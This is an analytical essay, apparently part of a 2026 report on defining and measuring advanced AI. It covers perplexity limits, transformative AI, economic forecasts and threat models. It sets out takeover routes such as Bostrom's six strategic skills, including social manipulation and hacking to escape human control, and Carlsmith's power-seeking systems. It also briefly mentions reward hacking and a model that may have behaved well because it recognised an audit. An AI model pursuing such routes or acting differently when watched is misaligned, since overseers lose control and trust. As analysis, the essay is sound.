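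Pachocki's post also proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). A week later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that did not.

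Perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ", is not measured against a human average as an IQ score is. A log-perplexity of 0.70 on OpenAI's code does not show whether a model is better than a person at medicine, or by how much. Limiting AI's lead over people would require measuring that lead separately.

Perplexity does have one clear advantage over ordinary tests. Models eventually max out the tests, but perplexity still has room to fall. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the test came out in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so an honest score can hardly go above 93%.

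### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss figures. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

Loss depends only on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards, can make it far more capable with almost no change in loss. Kaplan compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale (Epoch AI, *Epoch Capabilities Index*). An article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the figures for each model.

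| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was the more capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also notes the gap between GPT-4o and o3 and attributes much of it to reinforcement learning. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, but capability scores of 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Over longer periods, loss and capability do improve together, as GPT-6.2 Astra shows.

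*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most. A low loss is therefore good evidence that a model is strong, and a rule could reasonably use it to trigger an inspection. But a rule should not exempt a model because its loss is high, since that is poor evidence that the model is weak.

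Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse than it is. For example, they could change how they finish pretraining or add other training objectives without weakening the final product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so developers would lose almost nothing by doing this. Hiding a model's ability on a broad index is harder, because the developer would have to make the product worse or lie about it.

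The third objection is that a cap on pretraining might make AI less safe. Labs would have a reason to train smaller models and use much more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue the score itself. Kaplan supports this with an automated audit of four Claude models that had the same training after pretraining. 机器之心 reports that scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest (lower is better).

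This evidence is weak, as Kaplan admits. It covers only four models, and Fable 5.2 also scored highest for awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved well partly because it recognised the audit. A good argument for OpenAI's position is that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but thinks stronger pretraining will also produce better monitors. Neither company has shown which effect is larger.

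Other critics have found problems with comparing losses between labs. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its average loss per token. Suppose two models each give the correct word a probability of 1/4. The first treats the word as one token, so its loss is 1.39. The second splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, so its average loss is 0.69, although its prediction is no better. Measuring loss per character would remove this distortion, but the labs would still need to test their models on the same text. Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 therefore don't establish which model is better.

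Even on the same text, the model with lower perplexity is not always more accurate. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves this mathematically. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives every correct answer a probability of 60%, so it gets all ten right with an average loss of 0.51. The second gives nine correct answers 99% and the tenth only 40%. It gets one wrong, but its average loss is just 0.10, so its perplexity is lower.

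Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The index would fix the worst gap in OpenAI's proposal, but as a single number it could still hide an uneven profile, just as a mean of 76 does.

### The frontier models of late 2026

The strongest models have surpassed most people by the widest margin in mathematics. OpenAI said in December 2026 that its AI had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous claim that a certain kind of four-dimensional shape must be an ordinary sphere. According to a headline on Paktechstan, the site that published Faisal's article, nobody had checked the proof yet. If the proof holds and research mathematics counts as its own domain, this is the kind of result one would expect from a system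 at the top of the narrow column in *Levels of AGI*, although one result cannot show that a system beats every mathematician in every branch of the subject.

The general column is harder to fill in because it requires comparing a system with skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and the capability index mainly compares models with one another. Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on Anthropic's version of the index, and an unreleased Anthropic model from November scores 186.3, but neither score corresponds to a percentile of human ability. The comparison between companies is also rough, because Anthropic tested its own models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's models at public settings.

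A mathematical result of this kind would add nothing to the ten-domain score, since GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025. Any rise since then has to come from domains where GPT-5 was weak. A model with full marks in nine domains and zero for long-term memory storage would have an arithmetic mean of 90 and a geometric mean of zero. Recent research on jagged models suggests that models newer than GPT-5 are still uneven, and a single score describes such systems badly.

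People disagree about whether AGI has already arrived partly because they use different standards. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that it had, because language models could already do so many kinds of task, however imperfectly. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* concludes that it has not. It requires a system to match a well-educated adult across the whole range of abilities, with no serious gaps, and the systems that researchers tested in 2025 fall short. Better test results could narrow this disagreement, but they would not settle which standard to use.

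The case that superintelligence has arrived is much weaker. *Levels of AGI* left the superintelligence cell of its grid empty in 2023, and *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) listed even the level below it, Virtuoso AGI, as not yet achieved. Both papers are too old to settle the matter for current models. But in November 2026 Altman and Brockman, who can see OpenAI's unreleased systems, still wrote of superintelligence as a future development, saying they would rather never build it than give up humanity's control over its future.

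## Transformative AI: defining a system by its effects

Karnofsky's term "transformative AI" describes AI by its effects on the world, whereas percentiles, domain scores and perplexity describe what a system can do. In 2016 Open Philanthropy was deciding which problems to fund and wanted to know how many people a development would affect and how deeply. It therefore defined the term by the size of the effect and left open what kind of AI might produce it.

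### Karnofsky's two definitions

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave two definitions. The rough one requires a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. This leaves a lot to judgement, so Karnofsky added a detailed version, which AI meets if it satisfies any one of three conditions:

- AI systems can do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology, and people eventually credit that technology as the main driver of a transition on this scale.
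- AI systems can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology centred on AI becomes the main driver of such a transition.

The condition about scientists covers AI that matters because of what it invents. If AI systems worked out how to build cheap fusion reactors, and historians later credited fusion with remaking the world economy, the AI would qualify as transformative even if it never did anything else. Karnofsky specified that the AI work unaided to distinguish such systems from the research tools of 2016, but thought human scientists working with the AI might get results even faster.

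The condition about paid work is the easiest to test because it depends only on ability and price, so an AI could meet it before any employer had used it. The condition is tied to the tasks of 2016, so it stays the same as people take up new kinds of work. Whether an AI meets it can depend on whether jobs or wages are counted. An AI that did only well-paid office work might cover more than half of the world's wages but not most of its jobs, since many people work on small farms or in shops.

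AI-centred technology could qualify as transformative without general intelligence. A network of cameras and message-reading software might let a government watch every citizen at little cost, even if it could do nothing else. Karnofsky gives a leap in surveillance as an example, but adds that whether it counted would depend on how events unfolded. The required change is so large that narrow systems may qualify only in principle. Nuclear weapons, for example, transformed warfare but did not change everyday life as the industrial revolution did.

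Karnofsky expected that any superintelligence or AGI would probably meet the condition about paid work, and intended "transformative AI" to be the more inclusive term. But a superintelligence that its makers kept locked in a laboratory would meet the detailed definition, because it could do most of the world's jobs, and fail the rough one, because it would not have brought about any transition. Karnofsky accepts that neither definition strictly implies the other.

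### How large a change

Most people who read the definition of transformative AI imagined too small a change, so Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a short note to correct them. He blamed the confusion partly on talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much smaller change. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the original industrial revolution was much larger than any around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. It was also larger than what people call the second and third industrial revolutions, so an AI that mattered only as much as electricity or the internet would not meet the definition.

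Other writers define transformative AI differently. The political scientist Allan Dafoe defined it in 2018 as advanced AI that "could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". This definition gives political power equal weight with prosperity, and "could" means that the changes need not have happened yet. Michael Horowitz, also in 2018, used the term for AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. His definition therefore excludes superintelligence, which Karnofsky's almost certainly includes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, collected these definitions and found all of them ambiguous. They ask, for example, how much change would count as radical.

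### Measuring the change by jobs or growth

Some researchers define transformative AI by a numerical threshold instead of a comparison with history. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, set the threshold at AI that transforms society by replacing humans in at least 50% of economically useful work. They included narrow systems, so a large collection of specialised programs could qualify together even if each could do only one job.

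Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a forecast of transformative AI for Open Philanthropy in 2020, defined transformative AI by its effect on economic growth. In the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Cotra explains that growth was roughly 0.1% a year before the industrial revolution and roughly 1% afterwards. By analogy, transformative AI is one system or a collection of systems that could make the world economy grow ten times faster. Cotra's forecast assumes that people use the software wherever it would be profitable.

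The time an economy takes to double shows how demanding this is. If it grows by a fraction *g* each year, the doubling time in years is:

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

At 3% annual growth, *g* is 0.03, so the doubling time T is 0.693 divided by 0.0296, or about 23 years. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, Cotra used a similar figure of 25 years for the present economy.

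| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after ten years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 | 1.01 |
| 1% | 70 | 1.10 |
| 3% | 23 | 1.34 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |

An economy growing at 30% a year would be almost fourteen times its original size after ten years, whereas at 3% a year it would have grown by only about a third.

Cotra's measure depends on how much growth accelerates. Measured by total growth, electricity, oil and computers would already have outdone the steam engine. Historical estimates in Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* have the world economy doubling five times between 1913 and 2019, to about 32 times its 1913 size, whereas it grew by only about half between 1820 and 1870. But growth accelerated more before 1913. The doubling time fell from 223 years to 83 and then to 33 between 1820 and 1913, and has since fallen only to about 19 years.

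A growth test also misses some outcomes that people fear most. An AI-run surveillance state could make a dictatorship permanent while the economy grew at 1% a year, and a war fought with AI weapons would probably shrink the economy. Both could be as momentous as the industrial revolution. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, lists growth as one of nine challenges, which also include income distribution, decision-making power and safety risks.

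Davidson's report measures the change in AI's abilities separately from the change in the economy. For abilities, it uses the percentage of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, weighting each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. Suppose people earned $50 trillion that year for cognitive tasks, including $1 trillion for writing software. If AI could readily automate all software writing, that would count as 2% of cognitive tasks. "Readily" means that firms would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year. There must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. Davidson focuses on how long AI would take to go from 20% to 100%.

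Automating all cognitive tasks need not produce tenfold growth immediately. Davidson counts a plumber's diagnosis of a leak as cognitive, but a person or machine still has to fit the pipe. In Davidson's economic model, an unlimited supply of cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if technology and the stock of machines and buildings stay the same. Further growth requires improvements in technology and in that stock. An AI could therefore reach 100% on Davidson's scale years before it met Cotra's definition, and it might never meet that definition if governments kept it out of most workplaces.

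### Three levels of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone propose three levels of transformative AI instead of a single threshold. The levels differ in how much of society the change affects and how extreme it is. All three require "practically irreversible" change, meaning change that no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources available. Electricity meets this standard because hospitals and trade now depend on it, and removing it would probably kill a great many people.

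| Level | Kind of change | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one area such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative AI | Practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | Change of the same breadth, extreme enough to alter measures of human progress radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions, which began with domesticated plants and steam power |

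In "The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence", the term "transformative AI" requires only an impact like that of electricity. Karnofsky's transformative AI corresponds to the paper's higher level, "radically transformative AI". A company that calls its product transformative may mean either of these, or only that the product will save its customers time.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought it plausible that the AI of their day could become narrowly transformative without further technical advances if governments used it widely enough. Their examples were surveillance that permanently changes what states can do to their citizens, and drone swarms that change war as nuclear weapons did. They also argued that a radical transformation might come from many separate services that together do most of the economy's work, without any single human-level system. If they are right,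 neither kind of change requires superintelligence.

But a change can be irreversible without being harmful. Electricity, for example, would be extremely hard to give up, and few people want to. Showing that a narrowly transformative AI is also a major risk would require showing how it could damage society, and how badly. Small transformations are also not a reliable warning of large ones. Nuclear weapons did not lead directly to a broader transformation, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that radically transformative AI could arrive without the lesser levels coming first.

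### Objections to defining AI by its effects

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, objects that defining AI by its effects doesn't help a forecaster identify what would cause those effects. AI that took power from all of humanity would count as transformative, since it would have changed the world at least as much as the steam engine did. But Carlsmith is trying to predict that takeover, so he uses a threshold based on particular abilities instead.

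The objection also affects the debate about narrower systems. The claim that only transformative AI could end human control of the future is true by definition, because any AI that did so would be transformative. The definition also allows for systems weaker than superintelligence, but that is not evidence that any such system could end human control.

An outcome can be worth naming before anyone knows its cause. Epidemiologists define a pandemic by how far a disease spreads, and a government can stockpile masks without knowing which virus will come next. A definition based on a mechanism could be worse if the mechanism turned out to be wrong. Defining transformative AI by its effects is therefore useful to a funder deciding how much AI matters. It is less useful to an inspector, who cannot tell from examining a new model how it will affect the next century. *Forecasting Transformative AI*,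 a later post on Karnofsky's Cold Takes, goes some way towards naming a cause. It loosely describes transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future", then concentrates on systems that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

It may also be impossible to confirm that an AI is transformative until long after it arrives. Muehlhauser suggests that the industrial revolution's eventual impact may have been more or less guaranteed by 1810, though most of it was still to come. Someone living then could have had all the available statistics and still missed it. The research group Convergence Analysis therefore separates the date when developers create such an AI from the dates when people deploy it and when it transforms society. Davidson warns that an AI might acquire dangerous abilities long before economic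 signs appear.

Defining the term by potential, as Dafoe does, avoids having to wait for the effects but makes the definition depend on a forecast. People who disagree about the future would disagree about whether an existing system qualifies. They might still disagree after a transformation, because it could have many causes, as the industrial revolution did. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no clear evidence that any single technology has produced change on this scale by itself. If AI, cheap energy and new medicines all arrived in the same decade and growth then took off, historians could argue for a long time about which was responsible.

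A system's effects also depend on social choices. The same model could transform a country that used it in every office but have almost no effect in a country that banned it. According to Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, whether surveillance technology permanently strengthens authoritarian governments depends more on politics than on technology. Cotra's assumption that people use AI wherever it is profitable removes some of this uncertainty, but profitability depends partly on laws and taxes.

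Defining transformative AI by its effects makes the definition depend on social choices. This is useful for forecasting economic change, because adoption affects the outcome, but it can mislead when judging danger. Davidson describes an extreme case in which regulation prevents AI from having almost any economic effect until a system with the wrong goals suddenly takes power. Until then, economic measures would have made that AI look unimportant.

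### How the definition changes the forecast

Small differences in wording can change a forecast by decades. Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and received 164 complete responses. They asked when AI systems would collectively be able to do various shares of paid human tasks at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave even odds of reaching 50% of tasks in ten years (2028), 90% in 25 years (2043) and 99% in 50 years (2068).

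Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest on the chance that, by 2043, AI could quickly and affordably learn to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. The judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put the chance at 0.4%. They took the contest's definition to mean that the systems must be in use at scale by then. They divided the path into ten steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier steps had succeeded.

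| Step | Probability by 2043 |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running the AI costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity expands massively | 46% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
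| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Much of the pessimism comes from how much the definition requires. The two steps of inventing and training the AI have a joint probability of 24%. Requiring a low running cost reduces this to 3.8%, and requiring robots and a huge expansion of chip production reduces it to about 1.1%. Allowing for the five possible derailments lowers it to 0.4%. By these estimates, a laboratory is 60 times as likely to have the necessary software by 2043 as the world is to be using it for nearly all work.

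Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities will almost certainly give a low answer. They defend the method by arguing that the steps are general enough to cover any likely route, and that they estimated each probability assuming the earlier steps had succeeded. For instance, they expect a world close to transformative AI to build chip factories much faster than the world does today, but also to face a higher risk of war.

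Their cost estimate is the most disputable number in the table. They guess that a human brain performs between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ operations a second, with several orders of magnitude of uncertainty either way. Davidson's report uses 10¹⁵. At Davidson's price of $1 an hour for a chip that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second, running the equivalent of a brain would cost $10 an hour on Davidson's figure and at least $1 million an hour on theirs. If Davidson's figure is right, the cost is already low enough, and the 16% should be close to 100%. The price of a model's work is known for tasks that models can already do, so the disagreement about the brain's speed now matters mainly for tasks they can't yet do.

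Three years later, the software estimates look too low. A 40% chance of finding a way for AI to learn faster than people was cautious, given how much OpenAI's o3 later gained from practising tasks with reinforcement learning. Cotra said in an interview with Wiblin that she expects AI to beat the best humans at any remote computer task in the early 2030s. The doubts about robots and regulation have held up better. Robots still fail at most household tasks, and politicians and AI companies are proposing limits on advanced AI.

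Better software alone cannot refute the estimate, however, because raising both software steps to 100% increases the total only to 1.7%. Raising the cost step to 100% as well brings the total to about 10%, a figure Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought would require unreasonably high probabilities. Anyone who accepts Davidson's cost figure and expects the software within a few years would already be at about 10%, and more optimism about robots or chips would raise the estimate further.

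A low chance of transformative AI on this definition would not mean a low chance of disaster. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders distinguish AI that takes over the world's work from AI that performs one exceptional and destructive act, such as designing a virus to wipe out humanity. Such an act would not require cheap labour, robots or skill at thousands of ordinary jobs. They also list language models that read and write as well as people among the advances that would not count as transformative. Such models arguably exist now, and some of the risks from narrower systems come from that kind of AI.

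### The evidence in 2026

The economists Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek write in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* that the world is on the threshold of perhaps the most consequential economic change since the industrial revolution. US productivity, or output per hour worked, is a reasonable place to look for early signs of this change, since many of the leading AI companies are American.

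US productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the highest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December. The first estimate, reported in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), was 3.6%. An annual rate is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year, and the actual rise over the three months was about 1.2%. A revision this large within five weeks is a good reason not to rely on a single quarter.

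Productivity growth is much lower over longer periods. Productivity grew by 2.4% over the year to the third quarter, revised up from the first estimate of 2.1% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the 2.2% average since 1947. If growth rose to ten times that average, or 22% a year, output per hour would double in about three and a half years. At the current 2.4%, doubling would take 29 years.

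AI may account for some of the recent improvement, but these figures cannot show how much. Output grew while hours worked stayed flat. Software taking over tasks would have this effect, but so could better management or a shift towards more productive industries. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly in the quarter, so the gains came from elsewhere. Workers' share of output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. AI replacing paid labour would lower that share, but there are other possible explanations for the fall.

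Slow economic growth is weak evidence that today's AI will never be transformative. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that technologies like electricity often raise productivity only after people have made many complementary inventions, and some economists think AI is going through the same delay. But growth would also be slow if AI were never going to be transformative, so slow growth isn't evidence that it will be.

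AI has not yet transformed the world by Cotra's measure or Karnofsky's rough definition. The condition about paid work is harder to judge, because an AI could be capable of most jobs before employers gave it any. The case that a transformation has already begun is strongest at Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's narrow level. Software engineering is a plausible example, since models can now complete tasks that take a programmer hours, and companies that reorganise around these models may find it very hard to go back.

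## The argument that superintelligence is not required

An AI could be dangerous long before it transformed the economy, and perhaps long before it became superintelligent. The argument for this has three steps:

1. Causing a given harm requires a certain set of abilities.
2. That set is much smaller than "virtually all domains of interest", the breadth that Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires.
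3. A system can have every ability in the set without having most of the others.

If all of this is true, a system well short of superintelligence could cause the harm. For example, shutting down a national power grid requires skill at finding flaws in software, moving through networks unnoticed and controlling electrical equipment, but not at medicine, teaching or poetry.

Bostrom's book is better known for an argument that starts from superintelligence. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a review of the book, reconstructs the argument as beginning with the premises that people will probably develop a superintelligence within decades or centuries, and that some superintelligent agent would then probably gain a decisive strategic advantage over every power on Earth. Neither premise implies that weaker systems would be safe.

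### What would defeat each step

The abilities needed to cause a harm depend on how the victims respond, so a list that ignores the response will omit some of them. If engineers can restart the power grid by hand within an hour, an attacker who wants a month-long blackout must also outwit the engineers, and later the police and the army.

The claim that an AI would need to excel in only a few domains is most doubtful when its opponent is all of humanity, because people would look for whatever it was bad at. An AI that was brilliant at hacking but could not tell when people were lying might walk into a trap, so it would need to be good at judging people too. This gives some support to McAleese's suggestion that existential risk requires deep, cross-domain understanding. Even so, the AI might never need to excel in virtually all domains, since people probably could not defeat it by exploiting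 a weakness at poetry.

The claim that a system can have only the dangerous abilities would be false if those abilities always came with many others. Becoming an expert virologist, for example, may require a capacity for scientific reasoning that would also make a system an expert at nearly everything else. Whether this is true depends on how AI develops, so it can't be determined from the definitions.

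The argument is more convincing for some levels of harm than for others. A system might need only one skill to cause a banking crisis. A catastrophe such as a severe pandemic requires more than that, but human accomplices could supply much of what the system lacks. Permanently ending human control is the hardest case for the argument, because the AI, or the people using it, would have to defeat every later attempt to win control back. Extinction is a partial exception, since a pathogen that killed everyone would leave nobody to resist.

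### Bostrom's six strategic skills

Bostrom's own book supports part of this argument. *Superintelligence 8*, another instalment of the online reading guide, lists six skills from the book that would be particularly useful to an AI trying to take over the world. Strength in one might help an AI acquire the others.

| Skill | Possible uses | How it might lead to other skills |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving the AI's own abilities | The AI builds the skills it lacks |
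| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals, overcoming opposition | It works out which skill to acquire next |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support | It persuades AI researchers to improve it |
| Hacking | Stealing money and hardware, escaping human control | It spends the money on researchers and computers |
| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance and space transport | It sells its inventions |
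| Economic productivity | Making money | It hires people who have the skills it lacks |

Bostrom gives the example of an AI that is good at AI research and uses this ability to build its own social skills. A commenter in the discussion under *Superintelligence 8* suggests several other routes, and thinks that a lot of money and human-level persuasiveness would probably be enough to get human researchers to improve the AI. The money could come from hacking or ordinary business.

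Bostrom's list covers six skills rather than virtually all domains, but it may require greater ability in each than the definition of superintelligence does. An AI has a "superpower" only if its ability in one of these skills substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of the world. An AI that could hack better than any individual would not qualify if the world's security teams could stop it by working together.

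Bostrom's takeover scenario supports the claim that building a narrower system could lead to disaster, but not the claim that such a system could take over without first improving itself. In the scenario, researchers build an AI that becomes good at improving itself. It then improves rapidly, perhaps acquires all six superpowers, plans in secret and only then acts against people, by which time it may well be a superintelligence. A law that banned only superintelligence might apply too late, because it would allow the system that starts this process.

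Bostrom makes a more direct claim about how little ability is needed, using what he calls the wise-singleton sustainability threshold. A "singleton" is an agent with no internal conflicts and no opponents, and a "wise" one is patient and careful about existential risks. A set of abilities passes the threshold if a wise singleton with those abilities could eventually take over much of the accessible universe. Bostrom thinks that human intelligence already passes, and that some sets of abilities that are strong in only a few narrow areas would too. Because the threshold assumes no opponents, it is better evidence about what an AI could do after taking control than about whether it could take control.

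Two commenters on the guide disagree about how much resistance matters. One worries that an AI that only trades shares could make trillions of dollars, which its owners could use to gain wider power. The other replies that the world would close its stock markets before letting one trader become so dominant. If so, the AI would need political as well as financial skill to keep growing. But closing the markets would itself be very disruptive, so an AI that failed to take over might still cause large societal harm.

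The computer scientist Ernest Davis questions whether more intelligence brings more power. Bostrom argues that a slight increase in mental ability over other animals made humans dominant, so a much larger increase would bring extreme power. Davis replies that brain size increased much more before humans appeared, without any such effect. He suggests that a superintelligence might be to a human as an elephant is to a mouse, and elephants do not rule over mice. This is a good objection to inferring power from general intelligence, but it is less effective against arguments about particular skills, since an excellent hacker could be dangerous whether or not general intelligence brings power.

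### Carlsmith's APS systems

Carlsmith sets a lower threshold than superintelligence, with three conditions. An AI that meets all of them is an APS system, short for "advanced, planning, strategically aware":

- **Advanced capability:** it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
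- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** its model is good enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, plans its moves but models only the game, so it lacks strategic awareness. A strategically aware system could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if people tried to switch it off, and would use that prediction in its plans. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't necessarily meet the planning condition, because writing a plan is different from choosing actions to achieve a goal. In 2021 Carlsmith thought that existing systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. That is no longer a safe assumption now that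 language models work as agents.

Planning and awareness matter because Carlsmith is worried about AI that seeks power. Contamination from a nuclear meltdown is hard to clean up, but it does not resist the cleanup. Similarly, an AI that does not seek power will not resist correction, and it can do only as much damage as its existing power allows. Carlsmith therefore finds it much harder to see how such an AI could cause an existential catastrophe by accident. This reasoning does not cover deliberate misuse, because people who misuse AI can seek power themselves even if the AI does not.

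An AI that was excellent at hacking and strategy but poor at medicine could be an APS system without being a superintelligence. Strategic awareness requires a broad understanding of people and institutions, so the AI would not be a specialised system. It would probably be a general system with uneven abilities, or several systems working together, which Carlsmith's definition also allows.

In April 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. The original estimate included a 65% chance that APS systems would become possible and affordable by 2070, so the implied risk if they do is about 8% (5% divided by 65%). None of these figures measures the danger from narrower systems alone, because APS systems also include superintelligent agents that seek power, and Carlsmith does not say how much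 of the risk comes from those agents.

One objection is that the APS threshold is too low. An AI that was slightly better than the best human at persuasion, and able to plan, would hardly be a match for all of humanity. Carlsmith accepts this, and says that some APS systems might not be very threatening even in large numbers. The threshold is meant to include every system worth worrying about, even if it also includes some that are not. Carlsmith also doubts that any threshold of ability is both necessary and sufficient for this kind of danger. Crossing the threshold is therefore a reason to start worrying about a system, but not evidence that it could overpower humanity.

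### AI that nobody could stop

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, define a dangerous system by what would happen after its release. They call an AI "prepotent" if it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far and no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if everyone in the group agreed to try. Prepotent AI is therefore transformative AI that nobody can stop. A country could ban a transformative office assistant if it disliked the effects, but a ban could not stop a prepotent system after its release.

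Critch and Krueger chose to look for "minimum viable existential risks" rather than start from superintelligence. They accept that a superintelligence could probably threaten human survival, but they think an AI could do so without all of the abilities in Bostrom's definition. They also wanted to avoid assuming that the AI acts roughly like a rational agent, which Bostrom's case for a superintelligence being unstoppable seems to rely on. They suggest three abilities that might each make an AI prepotent.

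Technological autonomy means outperforming the world's top scientists and engineers combined in new research. A system that could do this would certainly be dangerous, but it would hardly be narrow. It would be far ahead of people in physics, biology, engineering and much else, so it would already be close to superintelligence.

Replication speed is a better example of a limited ability. Critch and Krueger compare an AI that copies itself and uses up the Earth's resources to a virus that destroys a large animal. The virus is not more intelligent than the animal in any ordinary sense, and only has to get past its immune system. But a virus finds everything it needs to reproduce inside its host's cells, while an AI would need chips, electricity and factories, and people could cut off its supplies. People can also invent new defences, so an AI might need many other abilities to keep spreading.

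Social acumen means the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources. Critch and Krueger point out that Hitler's speeches and writings did much to bring about the Holocaust. He did not need superhuman scientific ability, but he did have a party and then a state to carry out his orders. Other countries eventually defeated him, so the example does not show that persuasion can make anyone unstoppable.

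Critch and Krueger also argue that a prepotent AI would probably kill everyone unless its makers took great care to prevent this. People can survive only within narrow ranges of temperature, air pressure and oxygen, while machines can work under the sea or on Mars. An AI that kept changing the planet would probably push one of these conditions outside the survivable range eventually. This is plausible if the changes are large and nobody can stop them, but it gives no further reason to think that a narrower system could become unstoppable.

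Prepotence would also be hard to use as a legal threshold. Critch and Krueger warn that developers might release a prepotent system without recognising it as one, and by definition they could not undo the mistake. An inspector would have to know which abilities to test for, and test for them before release.

### Tracking particular abilities

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, recommend that governments watch for three abilities:

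- highly sophisticated cyberattacks
- expert-level virology
- fully autonomous AI research and development

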